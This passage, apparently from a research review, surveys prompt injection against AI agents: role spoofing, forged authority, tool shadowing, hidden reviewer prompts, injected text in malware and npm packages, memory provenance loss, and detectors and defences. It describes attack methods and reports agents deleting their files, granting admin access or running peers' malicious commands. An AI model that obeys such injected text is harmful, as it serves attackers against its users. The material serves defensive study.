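In another, simpler test, the user's and attacker's tasks came from the same pool of actions, such as forwarding an email or changing a thermostat. The attack success rate exceeded 95% on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it was 72.5%.

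### Why models learn unreliable cues

Edelman and colleagues used a test they call "Who Said What" to separate the effects of style and format. They gave a model a conversation, quoted a few words from it, and asked whether the message containing them was a tool result. In one version, they merged several real messages into one, so that a passage in the style of one role appeared inside a message from another. In the other, they filled the messages with random web text, which gave no clue to the speaker, and surrounded some of it with imitation markers.

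Imitation markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash but misleading content almost never did, whereas misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than markers did. These results depended on the question's wording, so they do not give a fixed profile of each model, but they help explain why combining the two cues works so widely.

The two-layer network from Edelman and colleagues' proof suggests how the problem arises, because with different weights it can follow any of three rules. The content rule gives each token *x* a score ℓ(*x*) = log(*D*ᵤ(*x*)/*D*ₜ(*x*)), where *D*ᵤ and *D*ₜ are the token's probabilities in user and tool messages. A positive average means the message probably came from the user. The loose structure rule uses the latest role name that follows anything resembling an opening marker, while the strict structure rule requires a real special token before the name.

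| Rule | Clean conversation | Misleading content | Imitation markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Correct | Deceived | Correct | Deceived |
| Loose structure | Correct | Correct | Deceived | Deceived |
| Strict structure | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

All three rules work on clean conversations. The loose and strict rules differ only in a weight η, which sets how much an imitation marker counts. η is 0 in the strict rule and 1 in the loose rule. If the training conversations contain no imitation markers, changing η has no effect on the network's output, so training on them cannot favour the strict rule over the loose one.

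Edelman and colleagues then trained small two-layer models on artificial conversations. They started with mostly unmarked text, a tenth of which had markers made of ordinary tokens, and then used conversations with real special tokens. After these two stages, the models followed content and ignored imitation markers. Further training taught them to resist misleading content, but they began to treat imitation markers as real, and attacks that combined the two cues still worked.

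The pattern partly carried over to a full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, which initially failed every attack in the attribution test. After training against misleading content, it resisted all the new attacks of that kind but failed every time the attacker imitated Qwen's own markers, and it answered correctly in 36.2% of cases with other imitation markers. After training against imitation markers, it resisted all of those but still failed every test with misleading content. A developer who trains a model against one of these cues therefore can't assume that it will resist the other. This evidence comes from one model and one narrow task, and Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may overcome these attacks if their training covers them.

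### Comparing the true role with the perceived one

Edelman and colleagues' remedy relies on the true role of every token, which an attacker cannot change. The software that runs the model has this information because it assembled the conversation. If the software can also measure which role the model has internally assigned to a passage, it can flag any mismatch. Ye and colleagues had suggested using role probes this way but left it as an open question.

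The researchers first tried asking the model who had sent each passage. Its answers reliably showed which injections had deceived it, but the extra questions took a lot of computation. When the attacker added an instruction about how to answer these questions, the method caught almost none of the injections on Gemma 4 31B and only 25% on Qwen3.5-27B.

They then trained probes to distinguish tool output from other messages. The training conversations consisted of random tokens with real markers, so they contained no attacks and no writing style to learn from. The detector scores a tool result by its highest-scoring token, so an attacker can't hide an injection by surrounding it with harmless text. On both models, the probes detected more than 99% of role-spoofing attacks, with no false alarms on roughly 2,100 clean samples. They also caught every injection that included the instruction about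 how to answer. The test counted only attacks that had deceived the model at least once in eight runs. On this test, the probes did better than the best of more than 100 versions based on Ye and colleagues' design and than probes trained on examples of injections.

The detector catches only role spoofing. If a model correctly identifies a web page as tool output but still follows its instructions or accepts a false statement on it, there is no mismatch to detect. The detector also needs access to the model's activations, so a company using a closed model would depend on the provider to run the detector.

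*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026), an independent study, suggests how much this restriction matters when attacks are more varied. It adapted Ye and colleagues' probes to measure whether injected text registered as a system message, using 2,000 attacks on each of two open models. Results were reported as AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The probes scored 0.82 and 0.80 on attacks that succeeded, but 0.63 and 0.76 on those that failed. This indicates that role probes respond more to an injection's influence on the model than to its presence. However, the study did not test Edelman and colleagues' detector, and many of the attacks did not need to imitate a system message.

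### Claims of authority, forged senders and other agents

An attacker can also impersonate someone without imitating a chat message, for example by writing in a document that company policy requires a payment, or by using the boss's name. The role label is then correct, but the model can't determine from the label whether the claim is true.

Written labels can influence models more than real roles do. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models conflicting instructions and varied only how the instructions were delivered. In these conflicts, when tasks involved tools or files, models followed an operator's policy less often at the start of the system or developer message than at the start of a user message with a written label. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared in every model and setting. The conflicts involved no attacker,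 and the study did not include leading closed models. But anyone can write a label, so an attacker can easily exploit a model that responds to one this strongly.

*Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* (2025) applies this idea to tool results, using short false notes about "system policy" that direct an agent to the wrong next step. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports a larger test that placed a fabricated institutional notice in the memory of models from six vendors. The notice raised the rate at which OpenAI's o4-mini carried out the requested action by 88 percentage points. Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models never carried it out in more than 2,400 trials with explicit claims of authority, though a different technique that blended the instruction into its context did work on them. The paper cautions that the claim of authority may not have been necessary, because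 every model carried out a casual request when nothing prohibited it.

One person can also impersonate another, because the user role does not establish who is typing. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes tests of an agent on Discord, a chat platform where people can choose their display names. A researcher changed their display name to that of the agent's owner. In the original channel, the agent noticed that the account's permanent user ID did not match the owner's, and refused. In a new private channel, it had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the name. On the researcher's instructions, it then deleted its memory and settings files and gave the researcher administrator access. In a later test, the same impersonation led the agent to email its whole contact list a false accusation against a named person.

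These were individual cases, and several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The same agent also dismissed fake authority tags in another test. The impersonation worked because the agent identified the owner by name, which anyone could change, instead of by the fixed identifier that the platform also provided.

Agents can also place too much trust in requests from other agents. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested ran a malicious command when a peer agent asked it to. The researchers did not need a prompt injection at that step, because the receiving agent had terminal access and treated its peer's request as legitimate. An attacker who controls one agent in such a system may therefore be able to use another agent's powers.

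### A tool that changes how another tool works

Tool descriptions allow a more indirect form of impersonation, called tool shadowing. The supplier of one tool writes a description that includes false rules for using another supplier's tool, as in the WhatsApp demonstration. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) shows this with Cursor, a programming environment that contains an AI agent. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and to a malicious server whose only tool supposedly added numbers. They wrote in the adding tool's description that all emails had to go to a different address for technical reasons. The agent sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient.

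The agent never had to call the malicious tool, so a user who looked at the list of tools used would have seen only the trusted one. The user would have had to check the recipient's address in the call to notice the attack.

Invariant Labs recommends showing users the full tool descriptions, restricting how servers can affect one another, and "pinning" each approved version. Pinning records a cryptographic fingerprint of the description, and the software rejects the tool if the fingerprint later changes. This prevents a supplier from replacing a harmless description after approval, but it doesn't protect a user who approved a description that was already malicious.

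### Authentication outside the text

Software can check a source using evidence that the attacker cannot write. For the Discord agent, this could be the owner's permanent user ID, which *Agents of Chaos* recommends storing in the system instructions. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents recognise authorised requests, shows why this evidence has to come from outside the document. In some of its paired cases, the documents are identical, and only a tag from the surrounding software shows whether each is authentic. The agent should act in one case and refuse in the other, but it cannot tell which is which from the wording.

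Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *FATH*, use secret tags to authenticate the user's instruction and the model's answer to it. The process has four steps:

1. For each query, the application uses a cryptographic function to generate five new tags. An attacker who wrote a web page earlier cannot know them.
2. It puts one tag around the user's instruction and another around the external text.
3. The model answers the user's instruction inside a third tag. It uses the remaining two for its reasoning and for any response to instructions in the external text.
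4. Ordinary code extracts only the part with the authorised-answer tag and passes it on.

The model can therefore respond to an injected instruction, as long as it puts the response in the section that the application discards. Wang and colleagues tested the method against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knew the design but not the current tags. On GPT-3.5, the attack success rate was 0% for all three of the attacker's goals, compared with 61% to 84% with no defence. On Llama 3, it was 26% to 34%, compared with 60% to 98% with no defence.

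On Llama 3, the adaptive attack exposed the method's weak point by telling the model to put the attacker's answer in the authorised section. The code can verify a section's tag, but the model generates the content. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the model's ability to follow instructions, and that developers must design the prompts by hand for each application. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

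Authentication also cannot establish that content is true. If a user asks for the price on a web page and the seller has posted a false one, FATH would correctly mark the answer as a response to the user, but the answer would contain the false price. *AgentDID* (2026), which proposes cryptographic identities for AI agents, explains that one agent can verify another's identity but can't assume that the other is telling the truth about its workload or abilities, because an attacker may have compromised a genuine agent. In OpenAI's example of the altered company wiki, a signature from the wiki's server would likewise confirm where the page came from, even though an attacker had rewritten the security procedures on it.

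## Content that is labelled as something it is not

Unlike role spoofing, which disguises who is speaking, content relabelling disguises what kind of content something is. For example, an attacker might present a scam advertisement as already approved. A model can correctly identify the text as part of a web page and still treat the false label as true.

Relabelling takes two forms. In the first, the content includes a false description of itself, which the model treats as evidence. For example, an AI code reviewer reads both a code change and the programmer's description of it. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) showed that carefully worded descriptions can get known vulnerabilities past AI reviewers. *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, presents vulnerable code as a bug fix or a security improvement, or adds an invented expert assessment.

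In the second form, the attacker tells a model used as a classifier, such as a malware scanner, what verdict to give. The hidden sentence in the CV was an example. The model doesn't need to have tools or private data, because the attacker only wants the verdict.

Many real attempts combine mislabelled content with injected instructions, but the two need different defences. A detector that looks for instructions may catch the injected ones, but mislabelled content need not contain any. For example, a false claim that code has passed its tests can be worded exactly like a true one.

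### Who writes the label

Both forms work because the label is part of the text it describes, so whoever writes the content also writes the label. Unit 42's report on web injections begins with a note telling AI agents that the page is educational and that they should not follow the commands it quotes. The note is honest, but an attacker could put the same words above a real attack. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that a model cannot reliably trace such a note to its source.

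The surrounding software can instead label content by the channel it arrived through, so that the label does not come from the sender. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which an agent's software gives all web pages and tool results the lowest level of authority, and nothing written in them can change that.

Neither authentication nor a channel label can show whether an advertisement is honest or a program is safe. A classifier still has to infer that from content the attacker wrote.

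### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv, a public archive of research papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 such manuscripts, with the instructions in white or microscopic type. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three listed strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin considers 18 a minimum, because authors could hide instructions in the version they submit to a conference and remove them before posting the paper online.

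One author planned to withdraw the manuscript. Another defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin doubts this explanation, because a real trap would not need to favour the author. The organisers of ICML 2025, a large machine learning conference, also rejected the excuse in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). They compared hiding such text to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is misconduct even though reviewers are not supposed to accept bribes.

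Lin did not establish that the hidden text earned any of the 18 manuscripts a better review, and tests of these texts have had mixed results. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tried one on a model that ignored the instruction to leave out negatives and would have reviewed the paper favourably anyway. In Lin's test, hidden instructions made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

In a larger test, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (*Give a Positive Review Only*, 2025) inserted four of the real texts into 100 papers submitted to another conference, ICLR 2025, and had each model review every version three times. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

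| Hidden text | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.03 | 7.06 | 5.73 |
| Asks for a positive review | 6.92 | 7.73 | 5.78 |
| Asks for acceptance | 7.07 | 7.99 | 6.55 |
| Asks for both, with no negatives | 8.94 | 9.86 | 5.93 |
| Outlines the whole review | 7.71 | 8.45 | 6.97 |

The simple request for a positive review was the most common wording in Lin's sample, and it barely affected Gemini's or GPT-5's scores. The combined request, which only two manuscripts used, raised DeepSeek's scores close to the maximum. Zhou and colleagues also had a model revise the hidden text for up to three rounds, using feedback from a simulated reviewer. This raised the average scores from Gemini and DeepSeek to at least 9.75, but GPT-5's only to about 7. All these results depend on extracting the text from a PDF. Converting the pages to images would not expose the model to white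 text on a white page.

The best evidence from real peer review comes from ICML 2026, whose organisers used the same technique to catch reviewers who violated its LLM policies. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how they hid in every submitted paper an instruction to include two phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

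The organisers found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, in which reviewers had used a language model after agreeing not to. They rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule. Hidden text in a manuscript can therefore affect the reviews that people submit. But getting a model to include a stock phrase is easier than changing its judgement. The success rate also can't be calculated from the 795 cases, because nobody knows how many reviewers used AI undetected.

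A manipulated review also may not change a conference's decision. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, conclude that evidence of changed decisions remains limited. At the AAAI-26 conference, all 22,977 papers in full review received an official AI review, but these reviews gave no score or recommendation. The survey also describes an experiment in which researchers kept a paper's evidence fixed and repeatedly changed its presentation in response to an AI reviewer's comments. This raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and searching for white text would not prevent it because it used no hidden instructions.

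### Malware, software packages and advertisements

Security companies increasingly use language models to examine suspicious code, so malware authors have begun writing text for those models. In June 2025, an anonymous user uploaded a half-finished Windows program called Skynet to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. It contained text telling a model to ignore its instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research tested the program on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both models ignored the text and continued their analysis (*In the Wild*, 2025).

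Later that year, the company Koi found a similar message in a package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. The package imitated a popular code-checking tool and stole access keys and other secrets from developers' machines. Its code included an unused line with an instruction to the reader to forget everything it knew and a claim that the code was legitimate and tested. The line therefore used both forms of relabelling. Koi's own scanner flagged the package because of this line, but Koi didn't know whether the line had fooled any other scanner.

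The package had been downloaded 18,988 times when The Hacker News (2025) reported the discovery in December, but that does not show that the injection worked. Another security project had identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024. According to Koi, npm never removed the package, and the vulnerability databases did not flag the newer versions.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt, in Mac malware that the company links to North Korea. The malware contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired sessions and full disks, formatted to resemble an analysis tool's own prompt. They are apparently meant to make the model abandon the analysis or refuse to continue, so the attacker doesn't need the model to judge the malware harmless. SentinelLABS reported no success against a real tool.

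The advertisement for military glasses that Unit 42 found in December 2025 also used both forms. Its author claimed in hidden text that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement, presented the claim as part of new system instructions, and repeated the word "approved" many times.

The lack of confirmed successes in these cases is only weak evidence that such attacks fail. If an attack on a scanner succeeds, the scanner reports the file as clean and nobody has a reason to investigate, so researchers are more likely to find the attempts that another check caught.

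### How labels get lost without an attacker

Software can also mislabel content with no attacker involved. When a model summarises a web page, the summary is the model's own output, even if every fact in it came from the page. If the software saves the summary without recording its source, a later session has no way to distinguish it from something the user said. The following invented example shows how this can happen:

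1. A user asks an agent to research a supplier. The agent finds a forum post by a customer who thinks the supplier has probably moved to a new bank account. The post enters the context window as a tool result, which has no authority.
2. At the end of the session, the agent saves a note that the supplier uses the new account. The note leaves out both the forum and the word "probably".
3. A month later, the user asks the agent to pay the supplier. The software loads the note along with the user's saved preferences, and the agent sends the money to the account in the note.

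The customer may have made an honest mistake, but a thief could have posted the same sentence. By the third step, the text a detector checks would look like an ordinary note about a supplier. Training a model to ignore instructions in tool results wouldn't help, because the note would not be labelled as a tool result.

In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) study how the source of content is lost when an agent writes it to memory. In 30 synthetic attacks, memories written by the open model Qwen2.5-14B led to the unauthorised action 93% of the time, and a prompt filter made no difference. In a test based on AgentDojo, a smaller model rewrote outside content as the user's own history or workflow in 99% of cases, but only 8% led to the attacker's action. An agent's memory can therefore contain many mislabelled notes even when few attacks succeed.

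Kwon (2026) reports in *Manufactured Confidence* that two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, turned a tentative remark that someone was an administrator into a flat statement of fact. In a test without an attacker, the person had been an administrator but lost that status in a session the agent never saw. The agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 access requests with one product and 12 of 16 with the other. When the correction appeared in the same session, both products recorded it and the agent granted none of the requests.

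Kwon then gave five models the same false claim in different wordings. They generally accepted a confident statement whether or not it named a source, and citing an invented "system of record" worked no better than a bare assertion. Adding "probably" reduced wrongful approvals from 81% to between 0% and 40%, depending on the model. These were small, constructed tests, but they suggest that a memory system should preserve the original uncertainty, although this would not stop an attacker who states the lie confidently.

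### Labels that follow derived text

To prevent the loss of sources, software can store a provenance label, a record of where content came from, separately from the text and copy it to anything a model derives from that text. Xu and colleagues rank sources from unknown and external content up to statements the user has confirmed and system content. Their rule for a claim *q* in a saved memory is:

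authority(*q*) ≤ the lowest authority among the sources that support *q*

In the supplier example, the account number came from a forum, so the note about it would keep the authority of external content. The agent could still use the note to answer questions, but it would need the user's confirmation to make a payment. The model can't raise the authority on the note's label by writing that the user has confirmed the account, because the software accepts only a confirmation recorded through its own interface. The label has no effect unless software enforces it when the agent acts, which is the purpose of information-flow control.

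In Xu and colleagues' main tests, this method blocked every unauthorised high-risk action and allowed every harmless one that the user had confirmed. But the researchers assumed in these tests that the labels were correct. When they removed 20% of the source labels, the method still blocked every attack, but only 81% of the confirmed actions went through. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, 9% of attacks succeeded. They did not test whether users who are often asked for confirmation would start approving requests without checking them.

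Software also can't easily determine which sources influenced a sentence that a model wrote. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the model as a source with the lowest authority, so everything it saves remains untrusted until the user approves it. This is safer, but it restricts accurate notes too. Their design lets the user revoke a source, which invalidates every memory derived from it, including copies in old backups. They have not yet built the system, and they acknowledge that it cannot ensure a saved memory is correct.

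### Structured outputs and human review

A developer can restrict a classifier to a fixed set of answers. One moderation prompt in *FlexGuard* (2026), for example, instructs the model to output a single word, "ALLOW" or "REFUSE". If the surrounding software rejects anything else, an attacker can't use the classifier's output to pass a link or a new instruction to the next program. But the attacker usually wants only the wrong verdict, which is one of the permitted answers. The reviewers in Zhou and colleagues' experiment gave scores on a fixed scale, and the hidden text still raised those scores.

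Removing the author's label can work better. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, hiding the descriptions of code changes from the AI reviewer recovered all the relevant detections it had missed. A reviewer can examine code without its description, but can't remove all the authors' claims about their work from a research paper, because the paper consists largely of those claims. To find hidden text, Lin recommends comparing the words extracted from a file with those visible in an image of its pages, but this doesn't help against false claims in the visible text.

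A person can check the evidence before anyone acts on a verdict with serious consequences. ICML's organisers inspected every flagged review by hand, partly to check that the reviewer hadn't only mentioned the hidden phrases. But people can misread labels too. NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, hid similar instructions in its 2026 submissions. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had written the hidden instructions. He reversed his decision after finding hidden prompts in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss them online.

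Human review also fails if the person hands the work back to a model, as many of the 506 reviewers caught at ICML apparently did. A human or model checker needs evidence that the content's author did not supply. When Kwon gave three models an official staff directory to compare with the false memory, they made no wrongful approvals and still granted the legitimate requests. The directory was always correct in that test, so the result does not cover a second source that is outdated or poisoned.

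## The case for screening inputs with patterns and detectors

Supporters of screening want to stop injected text before the model reads it. In the recruiter's system, a screening program would check each CV and remove the hidden sentence, leaving the scoring model with only the candidate's jobs and degrees. The model would not then have to work out whose instruction to follow.

Screening requires no change to the model. A company that rents a closed model usually can't retrain it against injection, but it can run its own program on everything it sends. Sahana Chennabasappa, one of the Meta researchers behind the open-source toolkit LlamaFirewall, says in Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall* that it works with "any AI system, open or closed" that lets developers add security mechanisms. Screening can also take little computing power, because a small program can do much of it. Developers can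 add a rule against a new attack without waiting for a new model. Many attackers also reuse well-known wording. Google's search of the public web found few advanced attacks, so a tool that recognises the familiar ones could remove much of what agents currently encounter.

The largest AI companies already screen inputs. *Cybersecurity for Agents* describes Meta's free detector, Prompt Guard 2, and LlamaFirewall, which combines it with tools that look for hijacked goals and insecure code. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes detectors that check emails and files for Gemini. Microsoft (2025) offers its detector, Prompt Shields, to Azure cloud customers, and Anthropic scans all untrusted content that enters Claude's context in its Chrome extension. Security companies such as Protect AI also publish detectors. Meta argues in *LlamaFirewall*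 (2025) that agents need a real-time monitor as a final layer of defence because nobody has a deterministic solution to the risks they face.

### One email in a screening pipeline

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email. One message is about a late delivery, but its sender has added an instruction to forward the user's invoices to an outside address and has broken up some of the words with invisible characters.

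1. The software normalises the text. It removes characters that don't print, replaces look-alike letters with standard ones, and decodes passages in common encodings. The order now reads as ordinary English.
2. It compares the text with a list of patterns. None matches, because the sender avoided the stock phrases.
3. A detector splits the email into segments and scores each from 0 to 1. The delivery news scores 0.02 and the order scores 0.94.
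4. The software compares the highest score with a threshold the developer has chosen, in this case 0.90.
5. The score is above the threshold, so the software acts. It can block the whole email, strip out the suspicious segment, pass the email on with a warning flag, or ask the user what to do.

The detector works on segments because small detectors can read only short texts. Prompt Guard 2 accepts 512 tokens at a time, and Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* advises developers to split longer inputs and scan the pieces in parallel. In the document's examples, a greeting scores 0.001 and an explicit order to ignore previous instructions scores 1.000. Meta also built some of the normalisation into the detector. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes a change to how the detector divides text into tokens, made to resist attackers who insert spaces or fragment words.

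Products respond differently to a suspected injection. If every relevant file or email contains malicious instructions, Gemini withholds its answer. If only some do, it leaves out the unsafe content, and Google shows the user a notice explaining what happened. Microsoft lets the application's developer choose the response, but it can also alert the customer's security team, who can then link several incidents to one attack. When Claude operates a computer from screenshots, Anthropic's classifiers steer it to ask the user before acting on a suspicious screenshot.

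An agent's software has to screen every tool result. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* recommends screening each result before it enters the context, even though this adds delay. Once an injected instruction has made an agent send out data, the log contains only a successful, authorised request, so reviewing it later won't reveal the attack.

### Pattern filters

*SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, divides them into fixed rules, trained classifiers and prompted language models. Pattern filters are fixed rules, the simplest group. They may reject any input that matches a deny-list, or any that fails to match an allow-list. Developers often write the entries as regular expressions, a notation in which one expression can match many different strings. For example, one expression can match "ignore" followed by "instructions" with up to three words in between.

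A pattern filter always gives the same result for the same input. An engineer can see which rule matched and correct it. The check also takes far less time than running a language model.

Patterns are most reliable for material with a fixed form. *SoK* mentions a filter that finds phone numbers and email addresses. Web addresses also have a fixed form, and Gemini's software identifies external images in answers and doesn't display them. Google says EchoLeak's method of sending out data therefore doesn't apply to Gemini. An allow-list works well for a field that should contain only a date or one of a few product codes, but not for the body of an email, where a stranger may legitimately write almost anything.

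Google also uses patterns as emergency fixes until it can update its other defences. When its staff learn of a new attack, they can block it with a regular expression by changing a central configuration, which Gavish says is faster than updating a model. They then generate variants of the attack, retrain the detectors on them and revise the prompts of defences that use language models.

A test from April 2026 shows how little a keyword filter can achieve alone. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran nine open models on AgentDojo's banking tasks with four kinds of injection, giving 576 cases per model. With no defence, the agents called the attacker's chosen tool in 82% to 100% of cases. The researchers report results with defences for three of the models, and the table shows how often the attacker's tool call went ahead.

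| Model | No defence | Keyword filter | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 97.4% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 81.9% | 86.5% | 83.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.1% |

The keyword filter didn't lower the rate on any of the three models. The increases on Qwen-2.5-14B and Mistral-7B were only six cases and one case, so they are probably due to chance, but the increase on Qwen-3-14B was 26 cases. The filter failed even against injections that tell the model to ignore its previous instructions, the most obvious phrase to put on a deny-list. On Qwen-3-14B, these succeeded 81.3% of the time without the filter and 81.9% with it.

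A filter that removed the injections would have lowered the rate on any model, so this one must have left most of them usable. A filter can do this by deleting a matching phrase but leaving the attacker's request in the text. The result doesn't count against Google's patterns, each of which targets a specific attack that staff have already reproduced.

### Trained detectors and their thresholds

A detector learns from labelled examples, so it can recognise wording that nobody listed in advance. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, Protect AI's detector and PIGuard (first released as InjecGuard) all use DeBERTa, a family of small language models from Microsoft. Prompt Guard 2 has two versions, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, both far smaller than the models they protect. On a data-centre graphics processor, the larger version classifies 512 tokens in about 92 milliseconds and the smaller in about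 19.

The detector gives each input *x* a score *s*(*x*), and the software flags the input when *s*(*x*) ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold. Raising τ causes fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) tested one version of their detector on 1,272 attacks against agents and 339 harmless texts containing words such as "ignore" that often appear in attacks. At a low threshold, it caught all the attacks but flagged 27.1% of the harmless texts. At a higher one, it flagged only 1.8% of the harmless texts but caught just 12.4% of the attacks. The harmless texts were deliberately difficult, so ordinary email would probably cause fewer false alarms.

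Better training can improve a detector that gives attacks and harmless texts similar scores, but moving the threshold can't. Meta changed the training of Prompt Guard 2 to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless inputs, the 86-million-parameter version caught 97.5% of English jailbreaks in a private test, compared with 21.2% for its predecessor, which was the same size and equally fast.

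PIGuard's researchers generated harmless training examples containing suspicious words, so that the detector would learn to recognise a text's purpose instead of reacting to the words alone. Hashmi and colleagues similarly added difficult harmless texts to the training data for their basic text detector, which cut its false positive rate on other texts from the same collection from 65.2% to 0.6%. Its score on a separate set of injections fell only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.73, on a scale that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

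A detector's performance also depends on what its developers count as an attack. Prompt Guard 2 labels a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The first version had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions, but Meta dropped it because the category was "too broad to be useful". The narrower definition helps avoid false alarms, since honest emails often contain requests, but it might not cover an attacker's plain request to forward some invoices.

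### Judges and activation probes

A developer can instead prompt a general language model to judge the input. Such a judge needs no special training and can explain its verdict. Hashmi and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini for the probability that a text was an attack and a short explanation. It caught 75% of the 1,272 agent attacks and flagged 1.5% of the difficult harmless texts. The researchers' full system, at a strict threshold, flagged 2.1% of those texts but caught only 2.3% of the attacks. The full system did better than the judge on a different set of injections, and it ran locally, without calling an outside model for each input.

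PromptArmor uses a language model to remove injected instructions from tool results before the agent reads them. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that PromptArmor outperformed most of the specially trained classifiers they tested. They suspect that recent language models saw the standard attack templates during training. But in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a language model judge prompted to look for injections made almost no difference, so such prompting is not enough by itself. An injection can also target the judge.

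Like role probes, some detectors examine the protected model's activations instead of the text. Microsoft developed one called TaskTracker. Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on activations recorded when a tool result arrived, using runs in which the injection hijacked the agent and runs in which the agent kept to its task. With the threshold set to flag 5% of the unaffected runs, the classifiers caught 86% to 100% of the hijacked runs, depending on the model.

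On Qwen-3-14B, probes caught 97% of hijacked runs when they used activations from the tool result, but only 53% when they used activations from the agent's later tool call. These results are much better than the keyword filter's, but the training and test runs contained the same kinds of attack. The probes also need access to the model's activations.

### Testing what the text makes a model do

A probe lets the model read the text but can stop it before it acts. Several newer defences also run a model on suspicious text and observe its behaviour, rather than trying to keep every injection away from a model. They rely on the theory that an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly but still needs it to have an effect.

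*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier method called known-answer detection, which deliberately exposes a separate model to possible injected instructions. The software generates a random key, which stays secret even if the attacker knows how the test works, and tells this model to repeat the key while ignoring the text that follows. If the text is an ordinary email about a delivery, the model outputs the key. If the email contains an injected instruction and the model follows it, the key is missing and the software raises an alarm.

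An ordinary model makes imperfect bait because it sometimes ignores an injection that the agent would follow. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the bait model to be more likely to follow injections. They alternated between two steps. First they improved the injections so that the agent's model would follow them without the alarm being triggered. Then they trained the bait model to stop repeating the key when given these injections, but still repeat it for clean text. In tests with nine existing attacks, the detector raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of injections. Known-answer detection with an ordinary model raised false alarms on up to 10% of clean inputs and missed up to 21% of the most heavily optimised attacks.

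DataSentinel is weaker when the attacker wants the model to do its assigned task but get the wrong answer. A spammer, for example, may only need a spam filter to classify a post as harmless, and can try to do this without putting any instructions in the post. Much of the mislabelled content described in the previous section works the same way.

*MELON* (2025) tests the agent itself by running it a second time with the same tool results, but with the user's request replaced by a neutral prompt that normally needs no tools. In the delivery example, if the agent still tries to forward the invoices by email, the order must have come from the tool results. The software stores all the tool calls from this second run and compares them with each call *c* in the real run. It reports an attack if sim(*c*, *h*) > θ for any stored call *h*, where sim measures how similar the two calls are and θ is a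 chosen threshold.

AttriGuard, the defence that He and colleagues published in March 2026, keeps the user's request and weakens the tool results instead. The researchers start from the idea that tool results should supply facts for an action, while the user's request should supply the reason for it. They define the control effect of the tool results on a call *c* as

CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*)

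where *p*(*c*) is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the real tool results, and *p*₀(*c*) is the probability if the results gave it the same facts but no direction. A large value means that the tool results are driving the call. Providers of closed models don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison:

1. The agent reads the full tool results and proposes a call, such as forwarding the invoices.
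2. Another language model rewrites the results to make them less commanding. It turns structured data into plain sentences and changes instructions addressed to the reader into statements about what the text says. A stronger setting also removes the reasons given for an action.
3. The agent runs again with the same request and the same past actions, but with the rewritten results.
4. If it proposes the same call, the software carries it out. If it chooses the same tool with different details, a language model judges whether the original call fits the user's request.
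5. If the call doesn't survive this test, the software blocks it, returns a warning and lets the agent continue with the user's task.

In a test on GPT-4.1 mini, attacks succeeded 12.2% of the time when the rewriting only removed structure, and never when it also turned instructions into statements. He and colleagues keep the original text for the real run because rewriting can lose details the agent needs. When they ran the agent only on rewritten text, it completed 62% of ordinary tasks, compared with 71% for the full method.

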